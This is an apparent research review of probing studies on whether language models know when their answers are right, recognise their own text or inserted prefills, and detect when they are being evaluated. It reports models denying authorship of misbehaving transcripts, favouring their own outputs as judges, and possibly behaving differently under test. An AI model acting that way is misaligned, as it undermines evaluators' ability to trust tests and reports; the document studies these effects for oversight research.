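Reasoning models often reach an answer, check it and try another method before they finish. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether hidden states reveal which of these intermediate answers are right. They split the reasoning of six models at expressions such as "wait" and "double-check", and used another language model to find and grade the answer in each part. They then trained a small neural network on the hidden state at the end of each part. In many cases, the best version was a linear probe.

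For an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the AUROC was 0.82 on grade-school maths, 0.84 on competition maths and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The ECE was at most 0.10 for most combinations of model and dataset, and 0.14 at worst. A probe trained on grade-school maths worked nearly as well on competition maths (0.80) but was close to chance on the logic puzzles (0.56).

The probe could also predict whether an intermediate answer would be correct before the model had written it. Its accuracy peaked at 79% near the end of each part, which is only slightly better than always predicting "right", since about 77% of the model's intermediate answers to these problems were right. The AUROC is better evidence, because always predicting "right" would score only 0.5.

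Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the same model's reasoning on competition maths as soon as an intermediate answer scored above a threshold:

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 88.6% | – |
| Probe score above 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Probe score above 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe's rule using the same number of tokens. A rule that stops once two successive intermediate answers agree would be a harder comparison, and it needs no access to hidden states.

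The researchers conclude that the model encodes information about correctness but fails to use it efficiently. The savings show that the model often writes more than it needs to. But they don't show whether the model ignores information it has, because an outside predictor trained on graded answers can find a good stopping point even if the model has no usable estimate of its own.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a model's final answer to multiple-choice questions, whether right or wrong. They tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. A linear probe on a single token performed near chance, so they used a probe that learns which earlier tokens to give weight to. They compared this probe with interrupting the model to make it answer at once, and with asking a second language model whether the reasoning so far had indicated an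 answer.

On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start of the reasoning, but the second model found no conclusion in the text until much later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative because the model keeps writing out deliberation after its choice has become predictable. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods predicted the final choice poorly at first and improved gradually.

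The comparison with the second model may overstate the gap on easy questions. The researchers told that model to report only a conclusion already present in the reasoning, not to work out the answer. If it had answered the easy questions itself, it would often have predicted DeepSeek-R1's choice, because both models would usually be right.

They also stopped DeepSeek-R1 early and used the option the probe favoured as the answer. With thresholds that kept 97% of the original accuracy, this saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 50% on GPQA-Diamond.

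The retractions discussed earlier were more common when the model's choice was less settled, as measured by the probe's confidence. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation in 2.0% of reasoning steps when the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, and in 4.5% of steps otherwise. It is less clear whether retractions tend to come before or after a change in the probe's prediction. The usual order varied across combinations of model and dataset, and also depended on how the researchers defined a change.

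### How labels can mislead a probe

Kirin's study shows that a probe meant to predict whether a model's answer will be correct can easily measure something else. The study uses Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. In the main task, Horizon Logic, the model reads a few facts and rules, then decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

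Kirin first trained a probe on the part of each text before the line announcing the final answer. But in 56% of 1,557 answers, the model had already given the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe may be checking a finished answer rather than predicting one.

Kirin's test on GSM8K had a subtler flaw, because where each text ended depended on the label that the probe was supposed to predict. To keep the correct number out of the text, the procedure cut a solution where that number first appeared, if this came before the answer line. Other solutions ran on to the answer line.

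A token limit can also make the correctness labels wrong. If a correct solution needs 300 tokens and generation stops at 224, it counts as wrong. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of the model's GSM8K answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grading software could read were correct. Many of the original "errors" were solutions too long for the limit, so a probe that predicted remaining length could have seemed to predict correctness.

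To avoid the first two problems, Kirin generated new logic answers and read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning. It excluded texts in which a detector found an answer within those tokens. The test covered 412 answers, 45 of them wrong. The probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. The detector missed an answer in 15 of these texts, but the probe's advantage was just as large without them.

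### Difficulty, visible text and other models

The probe's gain over token confidence could still come from the difficulty of the question or from clues in the visible text. Kirin tested several predictors on the same answers:

| Predictor | Information available | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | Probabilities of the 48 tokens | 0.515 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | Text | 0.552 |
| Word-frequency classifier | Text | 0.641 |
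| Two measures of difficulty | Depth of the proof, length of the prompt | 0.686 |
| Hidden-state probe | Hidden states | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large | Text | 0.770 |

Whether the hidden states add information beyond the text depends on which text-only model they are compared with. The probe on the hidden states beat the word-frequency classifier and the small Qwen model but not DeBERTa, a model designed to classify text. DeBERTa's result also depended on how texts with more than one final answer were labeled. When Kirin graded the first answer instead of the last, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777.

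In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict, from the first step of a maths solution, whether Qwen2.5-3B would get the answer right. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.787, against 0.590 for a word-frequency classifier. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones, so they take the gap between the probe and the classifier as confirmation that the model conceals its errors. Stated confidence is clearly a poor guide to correctness here, but a word-frequency classifier is a weak baseline, and a stronger text classifier might have closed much of the gap.

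To test difficulty more carefully, Kirin generated 1,164 logic questions with deeper proofs and fixed the analysis in advance. Token confidence combined with six facts about the question, such as its length and the number of rules, reached an AUROC of 0.681. The hidden states alone reached 0.683. Adding the hidden states to confidence and the six facts raised the AUROC by 0.053 to 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement (−0.006 to 0.109) includes zero, so the test does not establish that the hidden states add anything. One of the six facts was which option is correct. Nobody would know this for a new question, but it is a fair control because the hidden states contain it.

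Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used a second language model as the control. They gave the same questions to two models and trained a probe on each one's hidden states to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. If the first model has information about itself that the second lacks, the probe trained on the first model's hidden states should predict better.

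Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, another model's hidden states usually predicted whether a model would answer correctly about as well as its own did. One reason is that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so a signal that predicts one model's success also predicts the other's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that only one of the two models got right.

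On these questions, a model's own hidden states had a consistent advantage of about 5% for facts and none for maths. The factual advantage grew from the early-to-middle layers onward, which is consistent with the model either retrieving a particular fact from memory or failing to. A question may be equally hard for two models in general, even if only one of them learned the answer in training. The advantage is small, but it is the best evidence here that a model's hidden states carry information specific to that model about whether its answer will be correct.

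Performance also drops when the subject matter varies. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) collected 347,496 answers with reasoning from six models, covering medicine, finance, law, maths and general questions. It trained more than ten kinds of predictor on some datasets and tested them on others. The best average AUROC, 0.672, came from a predictor that read only the text. The best ECE, 0.148, came from a different predictor that used the structure of the reasoning. More complex methods did not reliably beat simpler ones. The models could write at most 4,096 tokens, so some of the errors may be solutions that were cut off.

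### Right and wrong answers to the same question

Kirin's within-question test, which holds difficulty fixed, used the second set of logic questions. Of the held-out questions, 43 had both right and wrong answers, which gave 73 pairs. After 48 tokens, the probe's success rate was 74% (95% interval, 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for token confidence and the facts about the question.

From the visible text alone, the word-frequency classifier ranked 75% of the pairs correctly and DeBERTa 72%. Kirin also found that the probe's success depended on which answer came first. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually came earlier in the text than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of pairs correctly when the wrong answer came earlier, but only 52% of the rest, which is close to chance. The probe may be detecting that the model will reach a conclusion soon, since quick conclusions are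 more often wrong in this task. That would still be information about the model's coming output, but it would be closer to remaining length than to a judgement of correctness.

Results on other tasks are weaker:

- On GSM8K, Kirin's probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, which is consistent with chance.
- On a sibling of the looped model with different training, it ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly, also consistent with chance.
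- On factual questions, Xi and colleagues' probe had a within-question AUROC of 0.65 in one model and 0.64 in the other, although it read the hidden state after all the reasoning. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers was about as accurate as taking the most common one.
- On maths, Yuan and colleagues found higher error scores for wrong solutions than for right ones to the same problem in several models, but each comparison rested on only 13 to 24 problems. In a reasoning model the difference was not significant and went the other way.

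In some settings, correctness probes can therefore distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, but this signal is much weaker than the reported AUROCs suggest. Most of the probes' success comes from separating questions the model can answer from questions it cannot.

### Whether the model uses its confidence

If a model's reasoning depended on an internal signal of correctness, changing that signal might change how well it reasons. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, and none consistently improved the looped model's performance. Giving extra loops to questions that a probe marked as hard did not reliably help either. The probe was more useful for judging finished answers. When the model could decline 30% of the questions, using the probe to choose which ones gave 92.6% accuracy on the rest, compared with 88.4% using surface features such as length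 and token confidence.

Yuan and colleagues had similar results. Steering away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. In the smaller of two models, picking the solution with the best probe score from 12 samples per problem gave 62% accuracy, while majority voting gave 75%. Mixing hidden states from correct solutions into new ones reduced accuracy to zero at one setting.

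They conclude that the error signal is diagnostic and not causal, but these experiments can't establish that. A hidden state from another solution brings in different numbers and a different stage of the argument along with any error signal, so incoherent text is the expected result. A causal signal also doesn't have to improve the reasoning. A model could detect that it is likely to be wrong and still be unable to find the right answer, and the signal might instead affect whether it answers at all.

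Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested that possibility. They gave models 1,000 four-option questions and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy. They then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option. For GPT-4o, confidence in the first round had about ten times the effect on abstaining in the second that question difficulty or any other predictor had. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

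To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B between high and low confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time at the strongest push towards high confidence. This is a large effect on a decision that ought to depend on confidence. However, the researchers built the steering vector by comparing questions where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with questions where the gap was small. The vector may therefore include a direct preference for or against the abstain option.

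In the statistical analysis, a shift in probability from abstaining to the real answers accounts for 67% of the effect. But the model chooses its response from those same probabilities, so the shift is nearly the same thing as the decision. The experiment supports a causal link between the model's output confidence and abstention, but it is weaker evidence that a separate internal estimate of correctness controls the choice.

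The evidence is more specific for stated confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model works out its confidence only when asked for it or earlier, while processing its answer. They gave Gemma 3 27B a question and its own earlier answer, followed by a request for a confidence rating, and intervened at different tokens.

Steering the hidden state at the newline straight after the answer changed the model's confidence rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. That state cannot depend on the request for a rating, which comes later. Steering at the position where the rating appears worked best at later layers, 30 to 35. The most direct test replaced the newline's hidden state with one from another question. A state from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating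 of a low-confidence answer. Swaps between answers of similar confidence had much smaller effects, so the changes were not just the result of general disruption.

These swaps left the text of the question and answer unchanged, so the model's report depended on an internal state and not only on rereading the text. The hidden states also explained variation in the ratings that token probabilities did not. The ratings were still a mediocre guide to correctness, separating right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.71.

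Training can strengthen the link between confidence and behaviour. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models to state, after each answer, how often they got that question right. The training signal covered only the confidence number, but the reasoning changed too. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model checked its own work in 20% of its answers, up from under 1.5%, and wrote longer answers when it stated low confidence. Training on random confidence labels led to shorter answers and lower accuracy. The longer answers at low confidence don't prove that low confidence prompted the checking, because the model states its confidence last and a long, hesitant answer could cause the low number.

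Models can therefore use some form of confidence when they decide whether to abstain and when they state how sure they are. The experiments here don't show that models, while reasoning, also use a prediction of whether they will be correct. None has isolated a signal that separates right from wrong answers to the same question, contains information a good reader couldn't get from the text, and changes the model's reasoning when a researcher alters it.

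## Testing whether a model recognises its own text

A model usually wrote the text already in its turn, but someone else may have inserted it as a prefill. Researchers call text on-policy if the model generated it in the current context, and off-policy if it came from another source. A model cannot distinguish its own answer from an exact copy, so recognising its own text can only mean detecting how closely the text matches what it would have written.

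### From predicting text to producing it

During pretraining, the model's guesses never become part of the text, so training does not reward it for recognising its own words. If it gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and the document continues with "Sydney", training adjusts the weights, and the model then predicts the word after "Sydney". Recent web text includes some output from earlier language models, so a base model can learn how such models write, but it has no reason to link that style to itself.

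On a common view, a base model is a simulator that can continue a text in the voice of any character from its training data and has no special tie to any of them. G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training may tie the model to one character, the assistant, because developers usually train the model to produce only that character's answers and often select those answers for usefulness or correctness. It makes sense for a model to spread probability over many continuations when it is predicting an unknown author, but a model that is itself the author could settle on one.

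G. and Lindsey call this a shift from simulation to enaction. If it happens, post-trained models should predict more confidently when the preceding text is their own, and they should settle early on the topic of an answer.

### Lower entropy on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey measured confidence by output entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over every token that could come next and p is its probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token, 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely and 2.30 if ten are.

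Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats when writing its own side of a conversation, compared with 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. G. and Lindsey report that entropy is three to four times lower on-policy than off-policy across model families and sizes.

Comparing a chat with web text changes the subject matter, the formatting and the author at once. To isolate the effect of the author, the researchers gave the Llama model its own answers and those of four other instruction-tuned models to the same 20 questions, such as "How do airplanes stay in the sky?". They put each answer in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or in plain text without chat formatting. The model's own answers produced the lowest entropy in all three formats, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn.

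To test whether Llama's answers were just more predictable for any model, G. and Lindsey had each of the five models read answers written by all five. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. If one model's answers had been more predictable for every model, all five would have had their lowest entropy on those answers.

The effect grew with model size, from near zero at about 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats at about 70 billion. Since small models show almost no gap in this controlled comparison, the three- to fourfold reduction is probably due in good part to the assistant format and the kind of text, not just to authorship.

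### When the effect appears in training

The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such gap on the same answers. That is a weak test, because the post-trained model had written the answers labelled as its own. OLMo-3 32B allows a better one, since its developers released checkpoints from each stage of training and G. and Lindsey could test each checkpoint on text it had generated itself:

| Checkpoint | Entropy on own text, assistant's turn | Entropy on own text, other formats |
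|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower | Higher |
| After preference training | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, wider gap | Lower, wider gap |

Supervised fine-tuning on example answers produced the effect only in the assistant's turn, and preference training extended it to the other formats.

Neither of these stages requires the model to learn from its own current output, so a model can come to recognise on-policy text without on-policy training. G. and Lindsey suggest a cascade in which post-training makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn, so the tokens it writes there have lower surprisal, which makes its next predictions more confident still. They do not have a complete explanation of why the effect emerges.

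The effect also depends on the character the model is playing. When all five models were told to write as a pirate, each still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate text. When a single model wrote and read text under eight different personas, its entropy was lowest when the writing and reading personas matched, and lowest of all when both were the default assistant.

### How surprise changes the next prediction

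A token's surprise is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it beforehand. If the software samples from the model's own distribution, the average surprise equals the entropy of that distribution. Text from another source tends to have a higher average surprise.

To see how surprise affects the next prediction, G. and Lindsey kept a context fixed, added one token from a chosen rank in the model's distribution, and measured the new entropy. They repeated this for 20 ranks in many contexts and found an approximately linear relation:

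ΔH/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β.

Here ΔH is the change in entropy, a is the model's sensitivity to excess surprise, and β is the change that occurs even if the token is exactly as surprising as expected.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The entropy is 1.21 nats. With illustrative values of a = 0.5 and either β = 0 or β = −0.3, the relation gives:

| Probability of the added token | Surprise | Relative excess surprise | New entropy, β = 0 | New entropy, β = −0.3 |
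|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.43 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.14 | 1.30 | 0.94 |
| 0.125 | 2.08 | 0.71 | 1.65 | 1.28 |

With β = 0, likely tokens lower the entropy and unlikely ones raise it, and these effects balance out when the software samples normally. With β = −0.3, entropy falls by 30% on average.

The sensitivity a was similar for the base model on web text, the post-trained model on web text and the post-trained model in a chat. The offset β was near zero for both models on web text and strongly negative in the chat. So even a base model becomes more confident after unsurprising text. When G. and Lindsey made the base model favour its most likely tokens, its entropy fell steadily as it wrote, but stayed roughly flat under normal sampling.

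The negative offset is harder to interpret because the researchers measured it only at the end of the prompt, where the added token is the first word of the answer. That word can determine much of the rest of a stock answer, so the offset may partly reflect the start of an answer rather than recognition of the model's own text.

### Steering surprise and steering entropy

Both surprise and entropy can be decoded from hidden states. G. and Lindsey sorted the states by each quantity and averaged them within each range of values. The averages formed ordered curves, much like the curve for line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

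These curves lay in nearly perpendicular directions for on-policy and off-policy text. That remained true when the researchers kept the model and chat format the same and replaced only the model's turns with those of a small Qwen model. The hidden states therefore differ with the source of the text, although the small model's answers probably also differed in content and quality.

Steering towards high or low surprise changed output entropy much more than steering along the representation of entropy itself. When the researchers pushed hidden states towards the average for high surprise, output entropy rose, and when they pushed towards the average for low surprise, it fell. The changes were roughly as large as the differences in surprise they were aiming for. When they steered along the representation of output entropy, with targets from 0 to 0.93 nats, entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in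 chats and 0.06 on web text. If the model set its entropy from this representation, a target one nat higher should raise entropy by about one nat, but the measured slopes were 0.011 and 0.035.

Entropy can be decoded but, as far as this test shows, the model doesn't use it. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the surprise push covered layers 0 to 39 and the entropy push covered only layers 4 to 20. But the entropy push was three times as large relative to the distance from the mean, so weak steering doesn't easily explain why it failed.

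G. and Lindsey don't know how the surprise representation changes the entropy. They conclude only that surprise accounts for part of the difference between a model's own text and other text.

### Settling on a topic before answering

An open question such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" lets the model choose the topic. G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each of eight such questions from the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B. For every question, the post-trained model's answers covered fewer topics and repeated the most common one more often.

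Some researchers infer from a model's consistent choices that it commits to a topic before its first token. But the choices could be just as consistent if the model picked the topic while writing its opening words. Hidden states at the end of a prompt do contain information that predicts features of the coming answer, including its length, but this doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

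A second experiment tested what happens when someone else chooses the topic. The researchers asked the model to describe haggis, took the opening words of its answer ("Haggis is"), and used them as a prefill after both the same request and an open question about food. The prefill fits what the model would have written in response to the request, but probably not what it would have written in response to the open question.

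Over the next few hundred tokens, the post-trained model's entropy was higher after the open question in all eight domains. G. and Lindsey attribute this to a conflict with the topic the model had already settled on. An open question also gives less guidance about the rest of the answer, which could raise entropy without a conflict. However, the base model's entropy was lower after the open question, which is evidence against that explanation. A stricter control would use a prefill about the topic the model usually picks.

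### Flipping the verdict on a prefill

G. and Lindsey also asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to report prefills. A system prompt told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. The model had to answer the question, analyse its answer for signs of a prefill and finish with a verdict. In the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

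To find out what the verdict depends on, they patched the model's stored record of the question. For every token, each attention head stores a key and a value, which later tokens use to retrieve information about it. The researchers replaced the keys and values of one question with those of its partner, for example swapping "Think of a food" for "Describe haggis". The visible text stayed the same. The patch worked in both directions:

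- The model received the open question and a prefill about haggis, which it normally detected. After the patch from "Describe haggis", the probability of the verdict "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth.
- The model received the open question without a prefill and chose its own topic. After the same patch, it wrongly reported a prefill in all eight domains, though not at every time the researchers tried applying the patch.

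G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores an intended topic at the question's tokens and compares it with what it wrote. Lindsey also concludes that models check what they wrote against earlier intentions. But the patch replaces everything the model stored about the question, including what the question was. If the stored question is "Describe haggis", an answer about pizza is off topic, and the model could flag it without any record of what it had intended.

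That simpler account does not easily explain the unpatched case, since haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food". But "Haggis is" would be an abrupt way to begin that answer, and the system prompt included an instruction to check whether the model would naturally phrase its first sentence that way. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on comparing the answer with the stored question, but it gives weaker evidence that the stored information is an intention.

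### Why implicit recognition and explicit report differ

The lower entropy on a model's own text and the verdict about a prefill could both have come from one signal. A prefill contains tokens to which the model assigned low probability. Those tokens raise its entropy, and the model might base its verdict on how unlikely they were.

The timing of the patch is evidence against this. G. and Lindsey could flip the verdict by changing the stored question after the model had finished its answer. The patch did not change the hidden states the model had already computed for the answer, including any representation of how surprising each token was.

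They also split the patch's effect on the attention output into the part within the directions that represent entropy and surprise, and the part outside them. Adding only the first part did not change the verdict, while adding only the second reproduced the full flip.

A model can therefore respond to its own text with low entropy, yet report on that text without relying on the entropy signal, as it did in this experiment. But the test covers only the comparison with the question, so surprise might still contribute to other judgements of authorship, such as whether an isolated paragraph is the model's own.

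### Asking models which text they wrote

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models to pick out their own summaries of news articles. GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at distinguishing its summaries from those of two other models and humans. After fine-tuning on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% accuracy.

Panickssery and colleagues also measured self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text above text that people consider equally good. Across their fine-tuned models, self-preference rose in proportion to self-recognition. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, but a test with labels offers some support. On one of two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their preference when the researchers swapped the labels showing who had written each summary.

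Results on recognition vary widely between tests. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models which of ten models had written a text, and their accuracy was close to chance. When asked only whether a text was their own, most models scored below 90%, the accuracy they would get by always answering "no" if all ten authors were equally likely.

Surface features can also make recognition look better than it is. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) found that Llama3-8b-Instruct used text length to identify its own writing. Once they trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could barely distinguish its writing from that of other chat models, if at all, though it could still distinguish it from human writing. When shown one text at a time, it ranked its own texts above human ones in 52% to 66% of cases, depending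 on the dataset, while the base model performed at chance.

### A "self" vector in Llama-3-8B

Ackerman and Panickssery then looked for the internal basis of these judgements. They took 290 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a human, for which the model had identified both authors correctly. They averaged the difference between the model's hidden states for the two texts to get a vector, then removed components linked to simple answers such as "yes", "A" or "me".

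Adding this vector at layers 14 to 16 could make the model claim authorship of every text, and subtracting it could make the model deny writing any of them. Ablating the vector at layer 16 lowered the probability that the model claimed authorship from about 50% to under 30%. The ablation didn't affect unrelated yes-or-no tasks, so the vector doesn't just represent a general tendency to agree.

They also added the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged, not at the position where the model answers. The model became more likely to claim that text as its own, even when it had to choose between two texts and neither option mentioned "me". The vector can therefore affect how the model assesses a text as well as which word it answers with.

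It is less certain whether the vector represents the model's self. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or technically complex. The vector may represent a style typical of chat assistants, which the post-trained model has learned to connect with the word "I". The base model's hidden states also differed along this vector between the two kinds of text, but the difference didn't predict its answers. Post-training seems to have taught the model to link the style with claiming authorship.

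### Familiar text as a rival explanation

A model may favour its own text simply because it finds the text easy to predict. Perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token, is low when text is familiar to the model. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' choices between two answers with human choices. Most of the models they could test favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, four of six models favoured their own answers about as often as other models' answers. For these models, familiarity could account for the self-preference without recognition of authorship.

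Familiarity, measured by perplexity, poorly explains a model's explicit claims about whether it wrote a text. Ackerman and Panickssery found correlations of at most 0.16 between perplexity and the model's judgements. On one dataset, the model's own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of pairs. Choosing the text with lower perplexity would have been right almost every time, but the model's judgements were barely related to perplexity.

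G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence. The model had very low entropy on these texts but almost never claimed to have written them, while it gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 to having written its own news summaries. It claimed its base model's summaries about as readily, but gave only 0.05 to summaries it had written itself under instructions to be a pirate. It seems to recognise the assistant's style more than the output of a particular network.

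G. proposes that the model compares how predictable a text is for two possible authors. Every persona can easily predict a famous passage, so its predictability doesn't help identify who wrote it. But the pirate persona can predict a pirate's summary much more easily than the assistant can, which is evidence that the assistant didn't write it. Across 22 personas, the assistant claimed the text less often when this gap, measured in entropy, was larger (a correlation of −0.81). The result doesn't show that entropy causes the claims, because an unusual style could raise the assistant's entropy and separately make it less likely to claim the text.

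G. and Lindsey suggest that implicit and explicit recognition work through different mechanisms. If so, the findings on perplexity and on explicit claims needn't conflict. Perplexity could affect which text a model prefers, while a different comparison determines what the model says about who wrote it.

A more recent test suggests that familiarity may not explain all self-preference either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how often judges wrongly passed answers that failed objective checks. It divided a judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on unrelated models' answers, so 1 means no bias. On a coding benchmark, the ratio was 1.48 among the most predictable quarter of answers. It was 1.88 for answers the judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. On the other two benchmarks,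 the ratio for the most predictable answers was close to 1.

A high ratio can also have causes other than recognition. A model that misunderstood a task when writing code will often misunderstand it again when judging the code. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) added a baseline for how well each judge evaluates answers to questions it gets wrong itself. With this baseline, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant. Some self-preference is also justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that capable models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better.

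### Newer models and agent transcripts

G. and Lindsey ran some of their experiments only on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and all their models were well behind the frontier. Their prompts were short and simple. The entropy effect might differ in agents, where the model's own words alternate with tool outputs, files and retrieved documents.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied the behaviour of newer models. They asked low-stakes questions such as "indie games or blockbuster games?", kept those that a model answered consistently, and then inserted text arguing for the other option. When asked afterwards whether it had written the text, Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never denied writing its own answers. With a stronger prompt, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

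The model could also return to its usual preference without reporting an insertion, as it did in 25% of cases after its reasoning was tampered with. When the insertion was the beginning of its answer, it more often did the reverse, flagging the text but still going along with it in 28% of cases. A change of writing style made Anthropic's models much more likely to detect the insertion but had little consistent effect on whether they resisted it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's preference. Reporting and reacting can therefore occur separately in newer models too, although these tests don't establish whether the internal mechanisms match those in Llama.

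The models used various clues to judge whether agent transcripts were their own. Claude Opus 4.5 was good at telling its own software-repair transcripts from others but was near chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some models were more likely to claim successful transcripts as their own than failed ones. The testing software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence of who had written the messages, and removing the tags changed its answers.

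Claude Opus 4.5 also denied writing 88% of transcripts in which an assistant had already begun to misbehave. Wang and colleagues had no genuine examples of such misbehaviour by the model, so they couldn't tell how often it would deny writing those too. It might deny writing anything so out of character, even text it had produced.

In controlled tests on 14 models, the best one, Claude Opus 4.6, distinguished original turns from replacements with an AUROC of 0.80 when asked. When the models only had to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned a replaced turn. So if a model doesn't mention a prefill during a test, researchers can't conclude that it failed to detect it.

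## Testing whether a model represents being evaluated

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. Developers use tests to predict how a model will behave in real use, and those predictions are unreliable if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

Some reasoning models write sentences such as "this appears to be a test", which researchers call verbalised awareness. A model might also distinguish tests from ordinary use without saying so. Asking the model doesn't settle this, because a question such as "Does this look like a test?" itself suggests a test. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for the distinction in the hidden states.

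### The standard recipe

Most studies follow the same three steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that match as closely as possible, except that one suggests a test and the other suggests real use.
2. At one layer, average the hidden states for each kind of prompt and subtract one average from the other.
3. Score new prompts by how far their hidden states lie along the resulting direction, and calculate the AUROC on a separate set of labelled prompts.

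In symbols, the direction and the score are

v = mean(h_test) − mean(h_deploy), s = h · v / ‖v‖.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. Two test-like prompts give (3, 1) and (5, 3), and their deployment-like partners give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so their difference, v, is (3, 0). The second number, which might represent the topic, is the same within each pair, so it cancels out. A new prompt with the hidden state (2.5, 7) therefore scores 2.5, and its topic doesn't affect the score.

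In Nguyen and colleagues' most useful pairs, the same question, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", is followed by "Yes" in one text and "No" in the other. They took the hidden state at the answer. Another set, which several later studies reuse, contrasts "You are talking to an AI evaluator" with "You are talking to a real user". The text in both sets states outright whether the model is being evaluated, which real tests and real chats rarely do.

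### A probe in Llama-3.3-70B

Nguyen and colleagues tested directions from all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which labels each prompt as typical of testing or of deployment. The best direction from the yes-or-no pairs came from layer 23:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Direction from the yes-or-no pairs | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters in the prompt | 0.598 |
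| Length of the prompt | 0.584 |
| Random direction at the same layer | 0.517 |

The direction clearly beat these baselines, but the comparison is somewhat biased in its favor. The researchers picked layer 23 because it did best on the same SAD prompts, and they made no such selection for the random directions. Length and special characters are also crude measures of how a prompt looks.

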